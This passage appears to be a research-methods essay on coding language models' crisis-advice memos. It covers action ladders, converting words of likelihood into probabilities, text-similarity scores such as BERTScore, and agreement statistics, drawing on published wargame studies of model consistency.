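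A memo to a president usually recommends both what the government should announce and what it should do. The coder should treat the recommended action as the main code, because it is what the adviser wants done, and record the recommended signal in a separate field. The original reef memos, A and B, would then match on immediate action but differ on signal, since only B's threat is public.

Signals can't always be separated from actions, because making a threat is also an action. Payne's list of actions includes several nuclear threats. A coder may also be unable to tell whether an adviser means a threat seriously. If an adviser writes "warn Veska that we will sink its patrol boats" and then moves on to another subject, the signal is clear, but it's unclear whether the adviser wants Orland to sink the boats. The coder should be able to record the action as unstated.

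### Are the rungs in the right order?

Researchers disagree about how to rank nuclear threats against nuclear use. Payne ranks a threat to destroy major cities (850) far above a tactical nuclear strike on a military target (450). In NDM Bench, any use of nuclear weapons ranks above any threat to use them, although Jensen and colleagues combine the two in some of their results. A memo that recommends threatening to destroy Veska's cities with nuclear weapons is therefore more escalatory on Payne's ladder than one that recommends a single tactical nuclear strike, but less escalatory on NDM Bench's.

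Payne also lets the threat's value vary. When the simulation calculates which side gains territory, it counts a threat against cities as only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon, on the reasoning that such threats carry little weight until someone has shown a willingness to act. This is reasonable, but a coder applying the rule to a memo would need to know what had already happened in the crisis.

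Political scientists have ranked real conflicts for decades. The Militarized Interstate Dispute data, which cover confrontations between states since 1816, have five levels of hostility: no military action, threat of force, display of force, use of force, and war. This scale places displays of force above threats, the reverse of the reef ladder used earlier. Moving the destroyers therefore outranks the threat, so whether private threats count no longer affects Adviser A's position, and both memos stay at "display of force".

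An established scale also lets researchers compare models with people. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), for example, matches eight simulation actions to the categories of another conflict dataset and compares the models with real governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015.

Scales made for past events don't always suit advice. In the dispute data, the top level is only for conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and a coder can't count the deaths in a war that a memo proposes. The level below is very wide. The use-of-force category in Jensen and colleagues' CFPD-Benchmark is similarly wide. It includes attacks, blockades, clashes and declarations of war, so a blockade in which nobody dies gets the same code as an air strike.

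### Are the rungs evenly spaced?

Even when everyone accepts the order of the levels, the numbers may imply distances between them that nobody has measured. The five levels of the dispute data run from 1 to 5, but the step from a threat to a display isn't necessarily as large as the step from a clash to a war. A researcher who averages the levels treats the two steps as equal.

Payne deliberately spaced the numbers unevenly, with all conventional actions between 3 and 100 and the nuclear ones spread from 125 to 1000. This has odd effects lower on the ladder. Payne counts a signal and an action as matching if they are within 50 points of each other, so a model that announces limited sanctions (20) and then orders artillery fire and air strikes (60) has matched its signal. Payne also described GPT-5.2 as acting passively when it signaled a nuclear threat but chose option 80, a full-scale assault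 with combined arms.

Researchers use the Goldstein scale for a different purpose, which is to score event data, or records of what governments did to one another. In GDELT, a large event database, each type of event has a score from −10 for the most hostile to +10 for the most cooperative, according to *MDAF* (2026). The score represents the event's expected effect on the stability of the target country, which isn't quite the same as the amount of force involved. Averaging these scores is useful for tracking whether relations between two countries improved over a year. Averaging them within a single memo raises the same problem as Plan P, because an offer of aid can cancel out an attack.

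Language models now also assign Goldstein scores. For *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025), a model first classified each event using CAMEO, a standard codebook. CAMEO's 20 main categories run from public statements to mass violence, as listed in *BIPOLAR* (2025). The model then scored the event based mainly on its classification. The scoring instructions allowed small adjustments for context but warned, for instance, against scoring a routine meeting as highly as a major peace treaty.

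Crisis memos would benefit from being coded in two steps, with the coder first naming the recommended action and then looking up its rung on the ladder. When two coders disagree, readers can then see whether they read the memo differently or agreed that it recommends a blockade but disagreed about how serious a blockade is. Researchers can settle the second kind of disagreement once for all memos, because it is about the ladder.

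Researchers who trust the order of the rungs but not the distances between them can use methods that need only the order. Solopova and colleagues compared the severity of actions with rank tests, which check whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another, regardless of how much higher. They found that all six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A study that reports average ladder scores should also calculate them with at least one other plausible set of weights and publish both results.

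### Advice that doesn't fit on one ladder

A conflict can also escalate by spreading to new places or drawing in more countries, which strategists call horizontal escalation. In the early 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration considered pressuring the Warsaw Pact by spreading tensions to other countries. Most ladders measure only vertical escalation, an increase in the level of violence, and Rivera and colleagues explicitly chose to focus on it.

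Suppose one adviser wants Orland to send its own destroyers to the reef, and another wants two allies to send theirs as well. Both plans are shows of force, but the second involves two more countries. A separate field for the places and countries each plan involves would capture the difference. Representing that difference on the ladder would mean deciding how many extra countries equal one rung, and there is no obvious answer.

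Vague threats are also hard to place. "All options remain on the table" could refer to sanctions or to an invasion, and leaders often use such phrases to avoid committing themselves. A coder who picks one meaning adds a detail that the adviser left out. *MDAF* puts warnings in a category called verbal conflict, along with condemnation and protest, so coders don't have to guess. This rule should be easy to apply, but it puts an ultimatum on the same level as a complaint.

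A finer scheme could count a statement as a threat of force only if it names a military act, and put vaguer warnings on their own rung. Adviser B's promise to "fire back" clearly meets that test. Adviser A's warning that the navy "will fetch the crew" is harder to place, because a navy might do that with or without shooting. The codebook could include A's sentence as a worked example so that coders at least treat it the same way.

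Finally, the right rung can depend on who is acting and against whom. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American supporters of a no-fly zone presented it as a low-risk humanitarian mission. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* recounts that NATO leaders rejected the idea because they thought this view underestimated the danger of escalation. Enforcing a no-fly zone against Russia could mean shooting down the aircraft of a nuclear power. Enforcing one against a country with hardly any air force is much less dangerous, but a coder who looks only at the name of the action would put both on the same rung.

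One solution is to let the coder adjust for context. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) lets its model make limited changes to an event's score based on the two countries involved. This makes sense for a history of relations between states, but it is risky in a study of advisers. The models in NDM Bench already chose nuclear options more often for North Korea than for the United States. If a coder also rates the same action as more severe when North Korea takes it, the score reflects the coder's treatment of North Korea as well as the adviser's.

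It would be safer to hide the countries' names from the coder and keep only the facts needed to place the advice on the ladder, such as "a nuclear-armed state". The researchers can then adjust the rungs themselves, using a rule they wrote before seeing any advice.

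## How are words about likelihood turned into probabilities?

Advisers often estimate how likely war is, usually in words. The conversion list used earlier for the two reef memos turned Adviser A's "unlikely" into 15% and Adviser B's "a real risk" into 35%, which made A look much less worried than B. Another respectable list would have given the two phrases almost the same probability.

### "A serious possibility"

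In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Two advisers who use the same phrase may likewise disagree about how likely an event is.

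Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10. He wanted analysts to save "possible" for events whose odds they couldn't estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to make the vocabulary official.

US intelligence agencies now have an official vocabulary, in a directive called ICD 203 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts who express likelihood must use these terms:

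| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The middle of the range for "unlikely" is 32.5%, so a coder using this table would find A and B only 2.5 points apart instead of 20. But B's "a real risk" isn't in the table, so its 35% is still the researcher's own guess. Researchers should also note in the codebook which version of the directive they follow, since *IC Analytic Standards* says ODNI approved a revision in June 2023.

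### How people read the words

Even when an official table gives each phrase a probability range, readers often interpret the phrases differently. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. On average, the readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32%. Adding a link to the table raised this to only 39%, and about half of the people who had the link never clicked it. Putting the range in brackets after each phrase raised the overlap to 66%.

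For *CAPphrase*, Adam Kucharski collected a larger set of answers through an online quiz, in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated how widely the answers varied. The last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of answers.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
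| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% |

Participants disagreed most about the meaning of "realistic possibility", although the phrase officially means 40–50% in the UK, as Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Most participants were native English speakers and many were highly educated, so a broader group might well disagree more.

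How people read a phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare, and also when its consequences were severe. A general table might therefore not suit nuclear use, because its rarity would lower the probability people read into a phrase and its severity would raise it.

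### How language models read the words

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten now-dated language models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than the average participant did. The models' answers also varied less than the people's, so a model used as a coder can stand in for a typical reader but will understate how much readers differ.

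Belem and colleagues then used statements that the models could correctly identify as true or false. When a statement was false, the six best models assigned the speaker's words a probability 7 points lower on average. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People's own knowledge affected their answers much less. A model coder that rates a war over the reef as improbable might similarly assign a low probability to the words of every adviser who calls war possible, which would make the advisers look more alike. The statements were trivia, though, and a model's prediction about a future war is probably less confident than its answer to a trivia question.

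Newer models still assign different probabilities than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 phrases without surrounding text. The models ranked the phrases much as people do but generally gave them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% in older human studies. Kent would not have given it a number. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent from run to run but increased the differences between models.

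Explanations also exposed some strange mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it estimated how likely someone was to type that exact prompt. Without the explanation, a researcher would have mistaken the 1% for an unusual interpretation of the phrase.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's numbers differed from those of 123 people on 12 of 17 phrases, with medians 15 points apart for "likely". The language of the text can also matter. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese changed little for most phrases but moved GPT-4's median for "we doubt" by 40 points. Translation may explain part of that shift, but it would also affect a study that compares memos in both languages.

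These experiments all concern how models read a phrase, but Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how phrases relate to accuracy when a model writes them. For each phrase, they calculated the probability that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct. The result for "very likely" was about 36%, compared with 85% in their table of human readings. The result for "likely" was zero, which is hard to take literally and may rest on only a few answers. These figures describe accuracy on a quiz, so they don't belong in a crisis codebook, but they suggest that converting an adviser model's phrases with a table of human readings may misrepresent how sure the model is.

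### Three ways to get a number

A researcher who wants a probability from each adviser can ask for it directly, ask the adviser to convert its own memo into one, or have a coder convert the memo.

| Route | The request | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited | "What is the probability of war within 30 days?" | The adviser's forecast in answer to that question |
| Restated | "What probability of war does your memo express?" | The adviser's reading of its own memo |
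| Inferred | "What probability of war does the author of this memo believe in?" | The coder's reading of the memo |

Asking the models for numerical probabilities is the best way to compare their forecasts, because no coder has to interpret their wording. It is less useful for learning what a president would take from the memo. Asking for a number first may also change the memo that follows, so it is safer to ask in a separate run.

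A probability requested after the memo is written may not match it. The adviser may make a new forecast instead of reporting the one in the memo, or the memo may include a condition that the question leaves out. If the adviser can still see its memo, it may choose a number that fits the text, so a good match doesn't prove that the memo was based on that number.

Even a single phrase doesn't always convert back to the number it was chosen to describe. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Always answering 50 would have produced an average error of 25, and four of the 19 models did worse than that. Some error was unavoidable because the models used only a limited set of numbers.

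Of the three routes, only inferring a number works on old memos whose authors are no longer available. Researchers already use language models as coders for similar work. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) used a model to rate how decisive other models' answers were, on a scale based on how people interpret probability phrases. Researchers should ask the coder what the memo's author believes, because the question "How likely is war?" may lead it to make its own forecast.

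Where possible, a study should collect both elicited and inferred probabilities. If an adviser's elicited probability is 10% but coders infer 30% from its memo, the gap is itself a finding, since the president would read only the memo.

### When two advisers both write "likely"

Suppose Advisers C and D both tell Orland's president that war is "likely". One coder records the word as a probability of 0.6 and another as 0.8. The study treats any probability above 0.7 as a prediction of war, so only the second coder's number counts as one.

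| | Adviser C | Adviser D |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: "likely" = 0.6 | No war | No war |
| Second coder: "likely" = 0.8 | War | War |

Both numbers fall within the ICD 203 range for "likely", and both are common readings in Kucharski's data. Models C and D agree in either row, but the study's conclusion changes from both predicting peace to both predicting war.

The coder's choice can also change whether the advisers agree. Suppose a third adviser, E, writes "65%". Under the first coder's choice, all three advisers predict no war. Under the second coder's, E disagrees with the other two, although 65% is an ordinary meaning of "likely".

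Much of this trouble comes from the cut-off of 0.7, which falls in the middle of what "likely" can mean. With a cut-off at the edge of a range, such as 0.55, the result would depend less on the coder's choice. Better still, the coder can record the whole range and the researcher can calculate agreement at both ends. If the conclusion differs between the two ends, the memos are too vague to support it.

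### Deadlines, conditions and undefined events

"War is likely" has no deadline, and a 20% chance of war this month differs greatly from a 20% chance this decade. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) compares older surveys by converting their results to yearly risks. In 1997, the median expert in one survey saw a 29% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 50 years, or 0.68% a year. In a 2005 survey, the median was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year.

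A probability p over n years converts to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n) if every year is equally dangerous. Crises rarely meet that assumption, since the risk may be highest in the first few days, so a coder shouldn't use the formula to invent a deadline that the memo lacks. Putting a deadline in the prompt is much easier.

The event needs a definition too. One adviser may count an exchange of fire between two patrol boats as war, while another has an invasion in mind. Williams and colleagues asked about nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people before 2045, which leaves little room for confusion. ODNI wants analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. Coders can record all three and mark any that the memo omits.

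Conditional forecasts are harder to convert. Adviser A wrote that war was unlikely "as long as both fleets keep their distance", but didn't say how likely it was if they don't. Suppose A privately gives war a 20% chance if the fleets stay apart and a 60% chance if they don't, and thinks both situations are equally probable. A's overall probability is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%, twice what the coder would record by ignoring the condition. "If the blockade holds, war is unlikely" likewise omits the likelihood of war if the blockade fails. The coder should record the condition next to the number and compare it only with forecasts under the same condition.

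Advisers do not always state the conditions on which their forecasts depend. An adviser who warns of "a real risk of war" may mean the risk if the president follows the adviser's plan, the risk if the president does nothing, or the risk overall. Two advisers who recommend different plans may therefore be forecasting the results of different actions, even if both write "war is unlikely". Researchers can prevent this by prompting every adviser to forecast the result of the same action.

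A codebook also needs rules for a few common phrasings. "We have high confidence that war is unlikely" combines a judgment about the evidence with a low probability, and the coder should record the two separately. ODNI bars analysts from putting both in one sentence. In "we believe it is likely", Kent would count only "likely". Treating both "we believe" and "likely" as 75% and multiplying them would give 56%, which the writer almost certainly didn't intend.

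Some memos give no likelihood. Coding these as 0% or 50% would invent a forecast, and inferring one from the recommendation is nearly as bad. An adviser might want the fleet on alert because war is likely, or because even a small chance of war is unacceptable. A model coder will usually supply a number if required to, so its instructions should allow "none given". The study should then report how often each adviser's memos received that code.

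### Comparing forecasts of rare events

Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong track records. The median forecast of nuclear catastrophe was 5% among the experts and 1% among the forecasters. The experts' median was five times as high, although the gap was only 4 percentage points. Log-odds show this difference better than percentage points do. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event.

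| Two forecasts | Difference in percentage points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 54% | 4 | 0.16 |
| 1% and 5% | 4 | 1.65 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 | 2.31 |

In log-odds, 1% and 5% are as far apart as 50% and 84%. Percentage points are still useful because moving from 1% to 5% adds as many expected deaths as moving from 50% to 54%. But for nuclear use, nearly every pair of advisers will look close in percentage points, so a study should report both measures.

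Log-odds also magnify the uncertainty in the coder's guesses. The middle 80% of answers for "remote chance" ran from 1% to 20%, a difference of 3.2 in log-odds, which is about twice the gap between the experts and the forecasters. In ICD 203, 1% and 5% both fit "almost no chance", so if the two groups had used that phrase instead of numbers, a coder would have recorded perfect agreement. Log-odds are therefore most useful when the advisers gave the numbers themselves. Even then, the researcher needs a rule for answers of 0%, whose log-odds are negative infinity.

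### Checking the coder against authors' own numbers

Researchers can test a coder's inferred probabilities on texts whose writers also gave numbers. The survey by Williams and colleagues would suit this well, if researchers can get the full responses, because the median participant wrote about 4,200 words explaining their forecasts. Researchers could remove every number that reveals a forecast, including phrases such as "one in twenty", and have the coder estimate each writer's probabilities. Comparing these estimates with the writers' own numbers would show whether the coder generally estimates too high or too low, and which phrases cause the largest errors.

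Asking the model coder for its own forecast in a separate run would also be useful. If its errors lean toward that forecast, its codes probably reflect its own estimate as well as the authors', as happened with the models in Belem and colleagues' study.

The survey differs from crisis advice in that people wrote the explanations to justify a number they had to give, and most of the questions looked years ahead. A second test could use memos by the adviser models. The researcher would ask the models for a percentage beside each statement of likelihood, delete the percentages, and see how well the coder recovers them. The coder will probably do somewhat better on this test than on ordinary memos, because advisers may choose their words more carefully when they also have to give a number.

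## Can a text-similarity score replace a coding scheme?

With options, ladders and probability tables, a coder has to decide what each memo means. With a text-similarity score, a program compares two texts and returns a number instead, so a researcher could compare thousands of memos without writing a codebook. Shrivastava and colleagues used such a score in the first study of how consistent models' free-form decisions are in a wargame. They measured how much one model's advice varied between runs, but the same score could be used to compare different advisers.

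### How the score works

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced the underlying method for judging machine translations and image captions. Older methods mostly count shared words, so they can rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, in four steps:

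1. A language model splits each text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "strike" gets different vectors in a memo about missiles and one about dockworkers.
2. The program compares every token in one text with every token in the other, using cosine similarity. For vectors x and y this is x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
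3. The program pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. This is greedy matching, because each token takes its best match even if several end up with the same partner.
4. The program averages the best matches for each text's tokens. One average is the recall R, the other is the precision P, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R) combines them.

Suppose one memo says "send destroyers tonight" and another says "withdraw destroyers". The similarities here are invented.

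| | withdraw | destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| send | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| destroyers | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| tonight | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The best match scores for the first memo's words are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. For the second memo they are 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.75. F1 is therefore 0.67. This is fairly high for two contradictory orders because both are about moving destroyers.

Zhang and colleagues also rescale the scores so that random pairs of sentences get about 0. Shrivastava and colleagues subtract the rescaled F1 from 1 and call the result inconsistency, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score about 1.

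### Testing the score on general questions

Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether the score responds to meaning more than wording. They had GPT-4o mini answer the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, and then rewrite its answers in different ways. They then compared each answer with its rewritten version.

| Change to the answer | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|
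| Some words replaced by synonyms | 0.08 |
| Clauses or sentences reordered | 0.17 |
| Meaning changed, structure kept | 0.37 |

The researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. They also added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about bananas, to answers. This raised the score most for short answers, even though the full original answer was still there.

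The rewrites with a changed meaning differed in what they changed. One turned a claim that Americans are working longer hours into a claim that they are working shorter hours. Another turned a sentence about who popularized peanut butter into one about chocolate. Reversing a claim can leave nearly every word in place, so a rewrite that does this might well score below 0.37.

Other similarity methods also handle reversals poorly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get similar vectors because the methods learn word meanings from the surrounding words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose methods failed a simple negation example. Shrivastava and colleagues used a language model with extra training in recognizing contradictions, which may have helped with reversals.

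A bigger problem is that the test compared each answer with an edited copy of itself, whereas the models in the wargame wrote every answer from scratch. Two officials who independently write up the same plan will choose different words and details, and the test doesn't show how high such a pair would score. The cut-off of 0.25 may be far too low for answers written independently.

### Do higher scores mean more disagreement?

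In the main Taiwan Strait experiment, a simulation consisted of 20 answers from one model to the same prompt. The researchers averaged the inconsistency across all 190 pairs of answers, and ran 20 simulations per model. All five models scored well above the levels that synonyms and reordering had produced. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

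The researchers published several pairs of answers with their scores. The pairs that scored 0.53 and 0.83 come from a later experiment that also varied the crisis and the model's role.

| Score | Model | The two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Both call for direct talks to de-escalate and for protecting naval personnel |
| 0.53 | GPT-4o mini | Both send more ships, but one proposes talks on maritime safety and the other live-fire exercises close to the adversary |
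| 0.72 | GPT-4o mini | One sends more ships to ensure overwhelming force, the other moves the task force away |
| 0.73 | GPT-4 | Both go to the United Nations, seek direct talks and strengthen the task force's defenses |
| 0.83 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | One keeps up a strong military presence and adds exercises, the other calls off dangerous maneuvers |

The pairs at 0.72 and 0.73 have nearly the same score, but the plans in the first differ on whether to move forces toward the crisis or away from it. The plans in the second are both largely diplomatic and differ in their details; for example, one withdraws a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other spends $200 million on automated defenses. The GPT-4 pair also scores much higher than the rewritten answers whose meaning had changed, which averaged 0.37. The scale therefore doesn't rank pairs by how much they disagree about policy.

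The score is more useful for comparing one model's answers under different conditions, provided their length and format stay the same. Shrivastava and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Inconsistency fell as they lowered the temperature, but even at 0.2 it was higher than they expected from texts with the same meaning. Rewording the prompt at temperature zero, without changing its meaning, caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2 in most of the models they could compare. These results show that small changes in the setup affect the text, but a coder would still have to check whether they affect the recommendation.

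### Grouping answers by what they imply

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried grouping answers that mean the same thing. They put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, meaning that anyone who accepts either one must also accept the other. A language model trained to recognize entailment made these judgments.

Inconsistency is the share of answer pairs whose two answers are in different groups. For n answers, it equals Σ(n − |Cᵢ|) / (n² − n), where |Cᵢ| is the size of the group that contains answer i. If 20 answers form two groups of ten, the inconsistency is 200/380, or about 0.53.

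In early tests, nearly every answer ended up in a group of its own, so the scores were too high to distinguish the models. The researchers then relaxed the grouping rule to require entailment in only one direction and no contradiction. This didn't help, because most pairs neither entailed nor contradicted each other. "Ask the United Nations for an urgent session" and "send more ships", for example, are different recommendations, but a president could follow both.

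This failure is a reason to be careful with the high BERTScore results. If most pairs didn't contradict each other, much of the measured inconsistency may come from advisers mentioning different things. The entailment model could have missed some conflicts, since a plan to pull ships back and a plan to keep them in place may conflict without explicitly contradicting each other. Comparing one recommendation at a time might work better than comparing whole answers, but someone would have to decide where each recommendation begins and ends.

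### Why did GPT-4 look consistent when it ranked options?

In another experiment, the models ranked 19 options, ranging from a high-level visit to Taiwan to a full nuclear attack, by how reasonable they were. GPT-4, which had been the least consistent model in free text, was among the most consistent here. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent.

Shrivastava and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is calculated from every pair of options. Nineteen options make 171 pairs. If two rankings put C of these pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders, tau is (C − D) / 171. They rescaled tau to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted it from 1, which leaves D / 171, the share of pairs in opposite orders. Two rankings that order 17 pairs differently have an inconsistency of about 0.10.

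The change in task may explain GPT-4's result. GPT-4 may have had stable priorities but described them with different details each time, and the ranking excluded those details. The options also appeared roughly from mildest to most severe, so a model could produce consistent rankings by staying close to the order of the list. When the researchers reversed the list for GPT-4o mini, its inconsistency fell, so the order affects consistency. They didn't repeat this test with GPT-4.

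The measure changed as well. Kendall's tau ignores wording, whereas BERTScore depends on it. Easy comparisons also raise tau. Four of the options are a targeted attack, an invasion and two kinds of nuclear strike. A model that always ranks these four below the other 15 orders 60 of the 171 pairs the same way every time. An inconsistency of 0.2 measured with tau therefore can't be compared with 0.2 in free text.

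Both changes may have contributed, and the published results can't separate them. Coding the existing free-text answers would help, because it would change the measure but keep the task. The answers are public, so this wouldn't require running the old models again. If GPT-4's coded recommendations vary little from run to run, BERTScore probably exaggerated its inconsistency. If they vary a lot, the ranking task probably made GPT-4 look more consistent than it is when it writes freely.

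A similar gap appears in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which applied the same inconsistency score to mental healthcare. Models that did well on multiple-choice questions could still write free-text answers far from the experts' preferred options. Some of that distance may arise because a free-text answer and an answer option can differ in length and detail even when they agree.

### Comparing policy texts with embeddings

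Many newer studies represent a whole text with a single vector, called an embedding, and calculate the cosine similarity between two texts' vectors. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) used embeddings to compare reasons for policy judgments. Five chatbot configurations scored 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms twice a day for 30 days, with a short comment on each. Vasilyev tested how well one model's comments on an item identified another model's comments on the same item. On a scale where 1 is perfect, different models averaged 0.80 to 0.84 for the presidential actions, compared with about 0.025 by chance.

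These results show that the comments were about the same item, but not that the models gave the same reasons. As Vasilyev points out, some of the success comes from topic words that every model uses. Two comments on a health law could match well even if one praised the law and the other condemned it. The numerical scores are better evidence of agreement. When two models judged the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only 4.3% of pairs.

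For the reforms, embeddings were worse than a word-overlap measure at identifying the right comments. Vasilyev suggests that comments on different reforms share a vocabulary of growth, institutions and long-run costs, so an embedding model scores them as similar. Crisis memos also share a vocabulary, including "de-escalate", "deter" and "reassure allies". However, in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), two word-overlap measures gave low scores to model-written policy recommendations that model graders rated as a good match for the originals.

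Embeddings also group policy statements differently from experts. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026), experts arranged statements on a canvas, placing similar ones close together. Even the best of 32 embedding models agreed with the experts 16 to 27 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. For example, the experts placed a complaint about central regulation closer to "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law" than to a statement about social inequality. The best model did the reverse because it did not capture that the Budget Law is a form of central regulation.

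In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain the general problem. Suppose an embedding consists of a part c that captures what the researcher wants to measure, such as the recommended action, and a part z for everything else, such as topic and style. The squared distance between two texts is then ‖c₁ − c₂‖² + ‖z₁ − z₂‖². This total doesn't show whether two memos are far apart because they recommend different actions or because one is more formal.

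Even a high similarity score is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models' answers to the same open-ended questions had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of these answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Their median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models' answers do converge somewhat, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

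The two reef memos would probably get a high similarity score whatever they recommended, because both discuss Orland, Veska and a group of destroyers. A researcher would need to know how similar memos about this crisis score when they recommend different things. That requires coding the recommendations, which is the work the similarity score was supposed to avoid.

### How house style affects comparisons

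Models also have recognizable writing styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the texts.

Differences in writing style could make models from different companies appear to disagree more than they do. When Sun and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts, the average rescaled BERTScore was 0.482 within a model and 0.220 between models, which would be 0.52 and 0.78 as inconsistency scores. Some of the gap probably reflects real differences in content. But if style contributes too, an American and a Chinese model that recommend the same plan could score as less similar than two runs of one model that recommend different plans.

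A fixed template can likewise make one model look consistent. In a published pair from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both answers begin "I recommend a three-pronged approach" and list similar steps in the same order. The pair scores only 0.25, where lower means more consistent. The similar advice lowers the score, and the shared template lowers it further. If Claude used this template often, that could partly explain why it was among the most consistent models.

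In Vasilyev's results, style is hard to separate from judgment. Comments from two settings of Claude Opus were nearly interchangeable, while the weakest matches were between one of those settings and Mistral or Gemini. The two Claude settings also gave more similar numerical scores, so their comments may have matched because of shared wording, shared opinions or both. Style can also change during a study. Partway through the month, an update to Mistral's service lengthened its comments on presidential actions from 31 to 90 characters.

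It is less clear how much style affects embeddings of whole texts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different questions were almost equally dissimilar whether they came from the same model (0.111) or different models (0.109). Style therefore adds very little to the dissimilarity when the topics differ. The researchers couldn't determine whether it adds more when the topic is the same, as it would be in a crisis study.

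Li and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the influence of style and topic, including rewriting texts in a neutral tone, replacing names with placeholders and keeping only the relevant passages. Rewriting alone may not be enough, given how well Sun and colleagues' program recognized rephrased texts. Keeping only the recommended actions and their conditions is more promising for crisis memos, but doing so is already most of a coder's work.

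A researcher who still wants to use a similarity score across companies should first have people code a sample of memos. If pairs of memos that make the same recommendation get lower scores when they come from different companies, the score probably reflects house style. It could still help coders find near-duplicates or choose unusual memos to read first.

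## Which agreement statistic should be reported?

Once every memo has a code, a researcher can measure the advisers' agreement with any of several statistics, which can lead to opposite conclusions. Two advisers can give matching advice in 97% of crises and still have a kappa below zero. Advisers can also recommend nuclear options equally often but never in the same crisis.

### Five statistics

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
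|---|---|---|
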